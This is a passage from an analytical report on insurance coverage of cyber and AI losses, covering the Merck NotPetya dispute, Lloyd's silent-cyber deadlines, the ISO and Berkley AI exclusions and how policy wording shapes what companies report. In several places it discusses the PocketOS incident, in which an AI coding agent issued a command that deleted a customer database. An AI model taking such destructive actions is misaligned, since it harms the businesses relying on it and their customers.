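In a 1922 case, two ships collided while travelling in a wartime convoy. They were in the convoy because of the war, but the court attributed the collision to faulty navigation, so the war risks insurance did not pay. The court needed a single cause to decide which policy applied, but an engineer trying to prevent another collision would want to know about both the convoy and the navigation.

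New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the Merck case, but the parties settled in January 2024, shortly before oral argument. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). More than 30 insurers were involved at first, but many had resolved their claims before the settlement. The food company Mondelez settled a similar $100 million dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022, according to The Record's *Merck settles with insurers who denied $700 million NotPetya claim*.

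The litigation did put some technical facts on the public record. According to an internal Merck report that the appeals court quoted, attackers had gained access to the accounting software's source code and update system before 14 April 2017. They hid back doors in its updates, and a Merck server in Ukraine received them because it checked for new versions automatically. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000.

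But the opinion does not discuss whether Merck had installed the available security patches, how well it had separated the Ukrainian server from the rest of its network, or whether the malware could reach its backups. Those details could help explain how the infection spread from one server to 40,000 machines. They had no bearing on the meaning of "hostile", so the judges had no reason to include them. The trial court did not need to decide who had carried out the attack. Some of the missing answers may be in the extensive evidence the two sides exchanged, but they settled before a trial that might have made those answers public.

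### How regulators and Lloyd's responded

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* on 5 July 2017, eight days after the NotPetya attack, but the document came out of a review that began in 2015. The PRA asked insurers to assess their silent exposure and reduce any they had not intended to take on. They could do this by charging for the risk and covering it explicitly, excluding it, or capping what they would pay. Boards had to review the total silent exposure at least once a year. The PRA did not ask insurers to record what had caused cyber claims.

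Progress was slow. In January 2019, Sweeney told insurers to draw up action plans by mid-2019, with dates for each step. Lloyd's, the London marketplace where groups called syndicates insure large and unusual risks, then set firm deadlines. In July 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced that every policy would have to either affirm or exclude cyber cover.

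The requirement first applied to policies that started on or after 1 January 2020 and covered the customer's own property, such as oil platforms, yachts and livestock. Liability insurance and reinsurance treaties would follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. Lloyd's used the PRA's broad definition of cyber risk, which included accidental data loss as well as attacks. Where local law prevented syndicates from changing a policy's wording, they had to assume for their own planning that the policy covered cyber risk.

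A researcher comparing claims over time needs each policy's start date and class, because the year of the loss alone does not show which wording applied. A one-year property policy that started in December 2019 could stay silent on cyber for most of 2020, while one that started in January 2020 could not. Intermediaries selling cover under an existing agreement with a syndicate did not have to change the wording until the agreement came up for renewal.

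The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, published four model clauses for property and marine policies in November 2019, seven weeks before the first deadline. Davison (2019), in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses*, described them as purely illustrative. Underwriters could change them or use something else, so a researcher cannot assume that two policies with a "cyber exclusion" exclude the same losses. Nor can a researcher look up what the drafters meant, because the association does not release the drafting history of its clauses.

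Small differences between the clauses could affect what an adjuster investigates. The property clauses LMA5400 and LMA5401 both exclude malicious and accidental cyber events. But LMA5400 restores some cover, including for fire or explosion after an accidental event, while LMA5401 restores none, according to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions*, a broker's guide. If a computer fault leads to a fire, an adjuster working under LMA5400 has to establish whether somebody caused the fault deliberately, because the payment depends on it. Under LMA5401 the insurer can refuse the claim either way, so the file may never include whether the fault was deliberate.

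The wording kept changing after the deadlines. In 2022 Lloyd's announced that cyber policies would have to exclude certain state-backed attacks, which addressed the gap Merck's insurers had faced five years earlier. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber Clauses* (2026) now matches dozens of model clauses to individual classes of business, with separate columns for affirming cover, excluding it and various combinations. A later PRA review of 54 insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates found ambiguous wording even in dedicated cyber policies, according to Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response*.

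### What clearer wording did for the data

When an insurer makes a property policy explicit about cyber, it also changes where a future loss will appear in the records.

| Property policy wording | Likely record of a cyber loss | Would a count of cyber claims include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | A property claim, possibly a dispute | Only if someone recognises and labels it |
| Covers cyber expressly | A property claim under a named provision | Yes, if the insurer records which provision paid |
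| Excludes cyber, and the company has a cyber policy | A cyber claim | Yes |
| Excludes cyber, and the company has no cyber policy | No payment, and perhaps no file | No |

Clearer policy wording can raise or lower the number of recorded cyber losses even if the number of attacks stays the same. If companies respond to exclusions by buying cyber insurance, losses once recorded in property files will appear as cyber claims, and attacks will seem to be increasing. Some losses will disappear from insurers' records if companies go without cyber insurance, which will make security seem to be improving.

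In the US, insurers report on their cyber business in a supplement filed with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. Trout and colleagues used NAIC figures to chart the number of cyber policies in force and their premiums from 2016 to 2024. These figures show how much cyber cover companies bought. The number of policies is also a measure of exposure, but a rough one, because a small shop's policy counts the same as a multinational's.

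Neither figure shows what went wrong in any incident, because totals for a whole insurer combine losses that began with a stolen password and losses that began with an unpatched server. The totals also miss silent losses, because a payment under an ordinary property policy is not part of an insurer's cyber business. By Verisk's estimate, that would have left out about 85% of the NotPetya loss. The chart also excludes specialist cover that foreign insurers sell into the US, and several of the insurers in the Merck appeal were foreign.

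Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators collect similar totals for AI cover, possibly with loss ratios, which divide insurers' losses by their premiums. Loss ratios would show whether the business was profitable, but they could mislead a safety researcher because they also change with prices. If insurers collect $100 million in premiums and lose $60 million, the ratio is 60%. If higher prices then raise premiums to $150 million and losses stay the same, the ratio falls to 40%, although the incidents are just as harmful. Cyber premiums did swing abruptly in 2020 and 2021, after a surge in ransomware.

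More detailed cyber data remained scattered, and major insurers set up a shared data organisation, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Paid claims also reflect only a small part of the harm. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach, and that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. According to CSIS, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Insurers' own files may hold better information about causes, but ending silent coverage did not by itself make that information available to researchers.

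### Whether the same remedy would work for AI

Trout and colleagues want the PRA or Lloyd's to set a date by which insurers must end silent AI coverage. This could work, because cyber losses were also spread across many types of insurance, and insurers dealt with that by writing different clauses for different classes of business. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) objects that AI losses could fall under so many policies that a single endorsement would be nearly impossible to write, but insurers didn't rely on a single endorsement for cyber either.

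The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that other UK insurers are making similar changes. Existing cyber wording may also apply to some AI losses. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5528A Cyber and Data Total Exclusion Endorsement* (2025) defines a cyber incident to include any error or omission in using or operating a computer system. An agent deleting a database, as happened at PocketOS, would arguably fit that definition. It would then be reasonably clear whether the policy covered the loss, but the insurer would probably record it only as a cyber loss.

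The main argument against relying on the precedent is that AI-related losses are harder to recognise than cyber losses. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand on infected computers, so nobody had to investigate whether a cyber event had taken place. AI's role is not always so obvious, especially when it was only a tool or part of the background. An agent that deletes data may leave a log, but the victim of a fraudster who used AI to imitate an executive's voice may have no way to tell how it was done.

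Insurance Insider argues that AI output becomes part of a company's own conduct, such as giving advice or hiring people. In one of its examples, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. The chatbot's role was obvious because the customer had dealt with it directly. In another, *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned a lawyer for citing cases that AI had made up. The AI's role came to light because the cases did not exist. If the AI had instead suggested a weak argument supported by real cases, a later malpractice claim might never have mentioned AI.

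There may also be less pressure to act, because Insurance Insider's sources expect AI losses to build up gradually, without a single event like NotPetya to expose them all at once. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses at many businesses at the same time. The PRA also began its cyber review almost two years before NotPetya, which shows that a regulator can act before a disaster.

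Competition may be a bigger obstacle, because prices for liability insurance have been falling and an insurer that excludes AI could lose customers to one that does not. CSIS cites a report that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses, but Insurance Insider's sources seldom see insurers use these exclusions. As of June 2026, the Lloyd's Market Association was still waiting for insurers to ask it for AI wording. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports that existing policies are expected to absorb a few large AI losses first, much as property policies absorbed losses from NotPetya.

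A deadline would probably make it clearer whether policies cover AI, especially if insurers chose to affirm cover. A professional liability insurer could confirm that it covers bad advice whether or not the adviser used AI, which would avoid the difficulty of defining AI's role. But the insurer would then have no need to find out whether AI was involved before paying, so this solution, though the simplest for coverage, could produce the least information for research. An exclusion gives the insurer a reason to ask about AI, but the investigation can end early if the insurer successfully invokes it.

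An insurer that wants to count AI-related losses would therefore need to record AI's role separately from the coverage decision. Starting now would be easier than it was with cyber, where PCS began counting silent losses only after the largest one had happened. Insurance Insider reports that liability claims involving AI have barely begun to appear in loss data, so an insurer that soon added a field for AI's role could use it for most future claims.

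## How to tell whether a policy covers, excludes or is silent on an AI loss

Data on AI's role in a loss is hard to interpret without a record of what the policy covered. As with cyber, recorded AI claims could fall because insurers had excluded AI losses rather than because AI systems had become safer. Somebody has to read the policies to find out, and the wording that determines coverage may not mention AI.

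### Six questions to ask of a policy

Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article by a US association of insurance agents, advises agents to check the form number and edition date of every endorsement, because wording that looks standard may be the insurer's own. With the whole contract in hand, a reader can ask six questions:

1. How does the policy define AI? If it has no definition, courts normally fall back on the dictionary or common usage.
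2. How closely must AI be connected to the loss? Some exclusions require AI to have contributed, while others need only an allegation that someone used it.
3. Which harms does the AI wording affect? An exclusion for bodily injury does nothing to a claim for lost income.
4. Does the policy have exceptions that restore some of the cover?
5. Does a sublimit cap the payment for an AI loss?
6. Which other policies might respond? If an AI-run logistics platform fails, for instance, the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks either cyber or property insurance might pay for the interruption.

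A policy with no AI wording is silent, but the insurer may still refuse to pay. A post-mortem on autonomous AI hacking, cited by CSIS and written with input from about 700 security chiefs, advised them to check how their cyber and tech E&O policies define "user". If a user has to be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers narrowing cover through definitions and revised base forms, without a conspicuous AI exclusion. A program that searched thousands of policies for "artificial intelligence" would miss these restrictions. In a dataset, "silent" should therefore mean only that the policy has no AI wording, and a separate field should give the likely outcome.

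### The standard US exclusions

Most US general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional endorsements that exclude losses from generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints the wording, which is a few lines long.

| Form | Policy it changes | Harms it removes |
|---|---|---|
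| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three use the same broad definition of generative AI, which covers any system that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses". Chatbots and coding agents clearly fit, but other systems are harder to place. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that lets through a whole run of defective products. Its only output might be "pass" or "fail". The insurer could call that a response, while the manufacturer could argue that nobody would describe an inspection camera as generative AI. Companies may not even know which of their systems meet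 a policy's definition (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, 2025).

The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Gallagher's broker alert, *What construction companies should know*, warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI was only one contributing factor. In an example from *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a contractor uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. A researcher who took the exclusion as evidence that AI caused the loss would overstate the estimate's role.

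Courts may take a narrower view because they tend to interpret exclusions against the insurer, as the New Jersey judges did in the Merck case. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* adds that an insurer may still have to defend its customer against a lawsuit that mixes AI and non-AI allegations. Policyholders could also point to an assault exclusion that ISO released at the same time, which covers "actual, alleged or threatened" assault and negligent supervision of the person responsible. The AI forms mention neither allegations nor supervision. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that there was no leading court case on AI exclusions as of July 2026, so a careful coder would mark borderline claims as disputed.

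None of the three forms has an exception. Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurance filings, told Big “I” members that they expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and can audit. That would help researchers, because these insurers would have a record of which AI systems their customers ran.

The PocketOS deletion meets both the definition and the causal test, because Claude Opus 4.6 generates text and code and the deletion arose out of a command it issued. But CG 40 47 would probably not change the outcome. General liability insurance covers harm to other people, so it would not pay for PocketOS's own recovery costs even without the exclusion. The rental companies lost data and bookings, and their claims would probably fail without it too. According to CSIS, ISO introduced endorsements in the 2000s and 2010s that removed digital losses from general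 liability.

An adjuster might cite the AI exclusion in a denial letter even when older grounds already justify the denial. Counting this as a loss that the AI exclusion removed from cover would exaggerate the exclusion's effect, so the coder has to ask whether the policy would have paid without it. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a scenario where AI output in a company's safety programme contributes to a worker's injury. General liability policies ordinarily cover bodily injury, so the policy could well have paid without the exclusion.

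### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies protect people who manage benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Insurance Journal, it also applies to a company's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI, and to the company's own AI policies and procedures.

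The word "alleged" in an exclusion can put false positives into a dataset. CSIS points out that an insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved. If shareholders accuse a company of letting a chatbot draft its accounts, the insurer could refuse the claim even if accountants wrote every line. Anyone who treated the exclusion as proof would then record an AI failure that never happened.

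If the rental companies sued PocketOS and its tech E&O policy had this exclusion, the insurer would have a strong case for refusing to pay. That would be true even if the companies complained only of lost bookings and never mentioned an agent, because AI was actually used.

The legal form of a claim still determines which policy's wording matters, which Fenwick calls "classification risk". A claim over defective software goes to tech E&O insurance, while a claim that a hiring tool discriminated goes to employment practices insurance, even if both products run on the same model. A coder should therefore identify what the claimant is alleging before checking what the policy says about AI.

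### A sublimit and an affirmative policy

Some cyber and E&O insurers still cover AI losses but cap the payment. Suppose PocketOS had lost $900,000 and held a $5 million cyber policy with a $500,000 AI sublimit and a $50,000 retention (these figures are invented). The insurer would have owed $850,000 for an ordinary data loss but $500,000 for an AI loss. The file would show a $500,000 payment, which reveals the sublimit but little about the damage. If many payments in a dataset equal the same round number, the losses were probably larger.

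AXA XL launched an affirmative generative AI endorsement for its cyber policy in October 2024. CSIS reports that it covers data poisoning (someone corrupting a model's training data), infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT. PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it would probably not qualify, and accidental deletion is not one of the three named risks. Even with the endorsement, PocketOS might have had to rely on the parts of its cyber policy that are silent on AI.

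Other products might come closer. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in cover, which it markets for failures of AI agents. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model's accuracy or error rate misses a target agreed between the insurer and the customer. That suits a model that gradually gets worse, but it might not pay if an agent deletes a database once while meeting its target over thousands of tasks.

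| Wording | Likely effect on a PocketOS claim | Suggested entry |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | None, because general liability would probably not have paid anyway | AI exclusion present, not decisive |
| CG 40 48 | None, because the deletion did not defame anyone or copy anything | AI exclusion present, not relevant |
| CG 35 08 | None, for the same reason as CG 40 47 | AI exclusion present, not decisive |
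| Berkley's exclusion on an E&O policy | The insurer could refuse the rental companies' claims | AI exclusion present, decisive |
| Cyber policy with a $500,000 AI sublimit | A capped payment, if the policy covers the deletion at all | Covered up to sublimit, or disputed |
| AXA XL's endorsement | None, because PocketOS did not run its own model | Affirmative cover present, does not apply |

Each entry describes one loss under one policy. PocketOS could have held several of these policies at once, so a single code for the whole loss would be wrong for at least some of them.

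### How far exclusions have spread

Insurers generally have to file new policy forms with state regulators, and these filings are the best public evidence of how far AI exclusions have spread. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of them were in force.

These figures count filing records, not policies or insurers, although the headline of Rosanes's later article put the exclusion on "thousands of CGL policies". The records come from 49 states and the District of Columbia, so there are about 82 per jurisdiction. A group with four subsidiaries that each filed one form in every jurisdiction would account for 200 records. By April the filers included Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

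Published approval rates differ widely. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the figure of more than 80% comes from the news site The Information and covers requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. Insuraviews studied filings from 1 January to 21 April 2026 and found that regulators had approved just over 41% and disapproved less than 1%. More than half had neither outcome, probably because many were still pending. Of the filings they had either approved or disapproved, regulators had approved about 98%. Their reasons for the few rejections included overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with state AI laws.

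An insurer may never add an approved form to a customer's policy. Big “I” explains that insurers often file forms to have the option of using them, and that underwriters then decide case by case. Some states approve a form automatically if the regulator does not object within a set time, which gives insurers a reason to file early. CSIS reports that AIG has filed an exclusion but told regulators or the press that it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September most insurers were still silent on AI, according to the report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

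About 40% of the generative AI exclusions Insuraviews found were in umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the policy underneath. If insurers exclude AI from these policies first, their records will understate the largest losses first. Suppose a company has $1 million of primary cover and a $9 million excess policy that excludes AI. A $6 million AI loss would appear in the primary insurer's data as $1 million, and the excess insurer might record nothing.

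According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that ISO was drafting new exclusions for agentic AI. The current definition does not distinguish an agent that deletes data from a chatbot that defames someone. If ISO defines agents separately, insurers could at least record those two kinds of loss separately.

In April, Hopkins (2026) presented *AI and Policy Wordings* to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, covering definitions of AI, an absolute exclusion and questions for application forms. In June, the association was still waiting for insurers to request AI wording. Without a model clause, a researcher cannot identify a London policy's wording from a form number the way they can with CG 40 47.

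John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, said the broadest AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for more nuance (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a commercial interest in the question because it earns money by arranging cover, but the lack of court rulings supports Doyle's point.

### Two maps of the market

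In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 threats, from hallucination to rogue agents, and 26 insurance products: 14 that expressly cover AI, six ordinary lines such as cyber and D&O, and six types of exclusion. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, then discussed their disagreements and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained. Language models helped find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions.

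| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues describe their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound, because the coders worked mostly from public statements rather than contracts and marked a risk such as hallucination as covered if an insurer's product page mentioned it. The percentages also depend on the choice of products. More than half of the 26 are AI products, and a specialist policy with a handful of customers counts as much as a form that insurers use across the country. For these reasons, the results don't show that insurers cover half of AI risks.

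The number of exclusions depends heavily on how one reads "arising out of". The coders marked ISO's forms as excluding only three threats, because they counted only those the public wording directly captured. They marked Berkley's exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies as excluding 39. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the ISO wording, read broadly, would exclude many more threats. If ISO's forms also excluded 39, the total would rise from 91 to 127.

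A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which CSIS reproduces, gives almost the opposite impression. It compares 14 AI risks with eight main lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80%, as excluded, 13 as available and nine as limited. But the table has no category for policies that don't mention AI. It also appears to count a loss as excluded where a line of business was never meant to cover it. For example, insuring financial assets against theft ordinarily requires a crime policy, whether or not the thief uses AI.

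The two maps differ mainly because they use different codes and products, so comparing them does not show how exclusions changed over time. The comparison would suggest that exclusions fell from 80% in October 2025 to 20% in June 2026, even though insurers were filing thousands of exclusions in that period.

### Whether silence or exclusion hides more

An insurer will struggle to identify AI claims if it does not know which customers use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. The association described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and said they collected little information about it when they sold policies. CSIS, which quotes the survey, also reports that 86% of underwriters at Lloyd's expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years.

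Underwriters may also be too confident. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. But underwriters who collect so little information have no good basis for their confidence. Some have started to ask for more. Beazley's underwriters, for example, now ask applicants structured questions about AI governance. If they also asked whether applicants run agents, the answers would give researchers some of the exposure data they lack.

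*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, makes the broader case. Its lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, which sells the kind of cover the report recommends. The other authors include academics and employees of insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the report notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. AIUC's commercial interest is a reason to check the report's reasoning against other evidence.

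Trout and colleagues argue that silence and exclusion both leave insurers ignorant about AI losses. Under silent coverage, an insurer may pay for an AI failure without knowing it, so the risk remains "unpriced and invisible". The Lloyd's Market Association's survey independently supports this point. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions may be necessary to end the unpriced risk, but businesses then bear the losses and the insurer has less to learn from. They want insurers to use each incident to improve their underwriting and help customers prevent the next one, which an insurer can hardly do if it never investigates the loss.

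The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried, because they think existing policies already pay some AI claims and the market will adapt. There is evidence for both points. CSIS finds general agreement that most current business policies cover AI, and employment practices insurance still covers discrimination by AI hiring tools. Cyber insurers have signalled that they will keep covering deepfake fraud, according to Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it.

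But adaptation may be slower than it was for cyber. When ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that insurers in the standard, state-regulated market have no equivalent product to cover what the AI exclusions remove. Specialists such as AIUC and Armilla sell AI cover, but their maximum limits are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

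For a researcher, whether the record identifies the AI system matters more than whether anyone pays. If Abraham and Sharkey are right, AI claims will keep going to ordinary insurers, who could investigate them but may file them under the same codes as any other negligence or data loss. If exclusions spread and specialists take over, claims will be labelled as AI from the start but will come only from companies that chose and could afford specialist cover. Those companies may be unusually careful, or may have bought cover because their agents were unusually risky.

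Insurers can also adapt commercially without learning much about what causes losses. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on their customers' security.

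## How policy wording changes what companies report

Reporting an AI failure to an insurer takes time and money, so a company that doubts its policy will cover the loss has less reason to report it. The policy's wording can also affect how a company describes a loss it does report, because the description may determine who pays.

A company might disclose an AI failure to its insurer, a regulator, a court or the public. Policy wording directly affects only disclosure to the insurer, but it affects the others indirectly. An insurer that accepts a claim may pay for an investigation, and the company can pass the findings to a regulator. A plaintiff may write a complaint with the defendant's insurance in mind. The public may hear about a loss only because the company and its insurer fight over it in court, as Merck and its insurers did. These audiences may know very different things. For example,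 the public knows a good deal about the PocketOS deletion, but perhaps no insurer does.

### When a loss is worth reporting

Suppose an AI failure costs a company an amount L, of which the company pays the retention, d, itself. The company thinks there is a chance q that its insurer will pay the rest, and reporting the loss costs k. If the company cares only about money, it will notify the insurer when:

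q(L − d) > k

Suppose an AI failure causes a company a $400,000 loss, its policy has a $100,000 retention, and reporting the loss would cost $90,000 (all numbers are illustrative). If the policy clearly covers AI failures, the company might put the chance of payment at 80%. The expected payment is then 0.8 × $300,000, or $240,000, so the company notifies its insurer. If the wording is ambiguous and the company puts the chance at 25%, the expected payment is only $75,000. That is less than the cost of reporting, so the company absorbs the loss without notifying its insurer.

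The $90,000 cost of sending a notice includes lawyers' fees, staff time and any increase in future premiums. The law firm Hunton's guide for policyholders, *Insurance Notice Tips, Tricks and Liquidity Risks*, says companies commonly fear that any notice will bring higher premiums, larger retentions or less cover. Hunton thinks the effects are usually milder, because application forms ask about known incidents anyway. But a company acts on the cost it expects, so an exaggerated fear can still keep a loss out of the insurer's records.

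The same numbers give very different results under four kinds of wording:

| Wording | Chance of payment | Expected payment on a $400,000 loss | Smallest loss worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly covers AI | 80% | $240,000 | $212,500 |
| Silent and ambiguous | 25% | $75,000 | $460,000 |
| Clearly covers AI, with a $100,000 sublimit | 80% | $80,000 | None |
| Clearly excludes AI | 2% | $6,000 | $4.6 million |

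The sublimit caps the expected payment at $80,000, so the company would never report an AI loss, however large, even though its policy expressly covers AI.

A change in wording can also make AI failures look rarer and more serious, even when the AI systems behave the same way. Suppose five companies lose $150,000, $250,000, $350,000, $500,000 and $1 million. Under the clear wording, the four with the largest losses report them, and the average reported loss is $525,000. Under the ambiguous wording, only the two with the largest losses report them, and the average rises to $750,000.

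If the model is right, ambiguous wording discourages companies from reporting losses, but a clear exclusion discourages them more. Ending silent coverage would therefore increase reporting only where insurers chose to cover AI losses explicitly.

This reasoning applies better to a company's own losses than to lawsuits. If customers sue, a liability insurer may have to pay for the company's lawyers from the start, so notifying the insurer can be worthwhile even if the company doubts that the policy will cover any damages. Insurers' records therefore probably overrepresent AI failures that led to lawsuits, compared with those that companies fixed at their own expense.

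### Rules that encourage notice

Companies that wait too long to notify their insurer can lose their cover. ECJ's *Traps for the Unwary in Giving Notice of Claims Under Insurance Policies* explains that occurrence policies generally require notice "as soon as practicable", and that late notice does not necessarily forfeit cover. Under the notice-prejudice rule, the insurer has to show that the delay harmed its position. Claims-made policies tend to be stricter. The law firm Reed Smith warns that some courts have let insurers deny cover to a policyholder that failed to report a claim, even though another company insured under the same policy had reported it.

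Late notice can harm research too. According to JD Supra, the court in *Hartford Fire v. iNetworks* (2020) ruled that a company had reported a computer compromise too late under its technology policy. The delay had prevented the insurer from investigating in real time or providing experts who could have limited the data loss. Staff might have forgotten details, and it was unclear whether anyone had kept the relevant hardware and software. A researcher using that claim file would face the same gaps in the evidence.

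Many claims-made policies also let a company report a problem before anyone has made a claim, by giving a "notice of circumstances". If a claim follows, even years later, the insurer treats it as made when the company gave the notice. If PocketOS had given such a notice in April 2026 and a rental company had sued in 2027, the lawsuit would fall under the 2026 policy.

A notice of circumstances, which reports a problem before anyone has made a claim, can bring some near misses into insurers' records. Suppose a company finds that its AI agent has been giving customers wrong tax advice, but nobody has complained. The company estimates a 10% chance of a $2 million claim. With a $100,000 retention and an 80% chance of cover, the notice is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $1.9 million, or $152,000. That exceeds the $90,000 reporting cost, so the company would send it, and the insurer would have a record of the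 failure even if no claim followed. With a 25% chance of cover, the notice would be worth only $47,500 and the company would not send it.

Other near misses do not qualify. If Railway's 48-hour delay had let PocketOS undo the deletion before any customer noticed, PocketOS would have had no potential claimant to name in a notice. Insurers are therefore unlikely to hear about failures that safeguards catch completely, although researchers could use those failures to learn which safeguards work.

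A notice of circumstances can contain more useful detail than an ordinary claim. Quirk (2026), an insurance broker, quotes a policy that requires five items: the wrongful act and its date, the harm it has caused or may cause, the insured people or companies who may face a claim, the potential claimants, and how and when the company found out. For an AI failure, the first and last items could record what an agent did and how long the failure went undetected.

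But a mistake in any item of the notice can lead to a loss of cover. In 2019, HRC Fertility notified its insurer, Evanston, that a former employee might sue, and named only itself as a potential defendant. The employee sued in December 2020 and also named several people who worked there. Evanston agreed to cover HRC Fertility but not the individuals, and a federal court upheld the refusal because HRC Fertility had not named them before the reporting period ended. Quirk points out that the company did not have to send the notice. If it had waited for the lawsuit, the individuals would have been eligible for cover under its newer policy.

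Quirk concludes that a company can comply strictly with such a clause only by listing everyone connected to the matter. A company reporting an AI failure might therefore name the engineer who set up the agent, the manager who approved it and every director. A researcher should not take that list as evidence of who was responsible.

It is hard for a company to judge how much detail to include in a notice to its insurer. According to Hunton, an insurer can reject a notice as too vague, but may argue that a later claim falls outside a very specific one. Companies may also hesitate to describe their own possible liability in a document that an opponent might obtain.

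Changes in cover can produce a burst of notices. Quirk explains that a company may file early if it expects its next policy to be worse, so that the older, better wording applies to any later claim. A company that learns its insurer will add an AI exclusion in January has a strong reason to report every questionable AI incident in December. MyNewMarkets' *'Claims Made' Coverage Tripped Up by the Trigger Language* describes policyholders similarly submitting a "laundry list" of potential claims when they changed insurers or could not renew. Someone plotting AI notices by month could mistake a rise caused by the new exclusion for an increase in AI failures.

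Ambiguity can also increase the number of notices. When it is unclear which policy covers a loss, policyholders and brokers often notify every insurer that might have to pay, a practice that the law-firm blog Policyholder Pulse calls well established. AI losses often create this uncertainty. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, describes how the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after criminals impersonated its executives on deepfake video calls. Rosanes thinks a claim for such an incident could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover.

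Once a company has prepared one notice, a second costs little. If it costs $10,000, even a 10% chance of a $300,000 payment makes it worth sending. A company may therefore report the same loss three times or not at all, depending on whether it thinks the first notice is worth preparing.

Duplicate reports can badly distort a dataset. Suppose 100 companies each report one AI failure under three policies, and only one of the three pays each company. Insurers will have 300 files, 200 of them closed without payment. A researcher who treats each file as a separate incident will count 300 failures instead of 100 and conclude that insurers refuse two-thirds of AI claims, although every company received a payment.

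### Who gains from calling it AI

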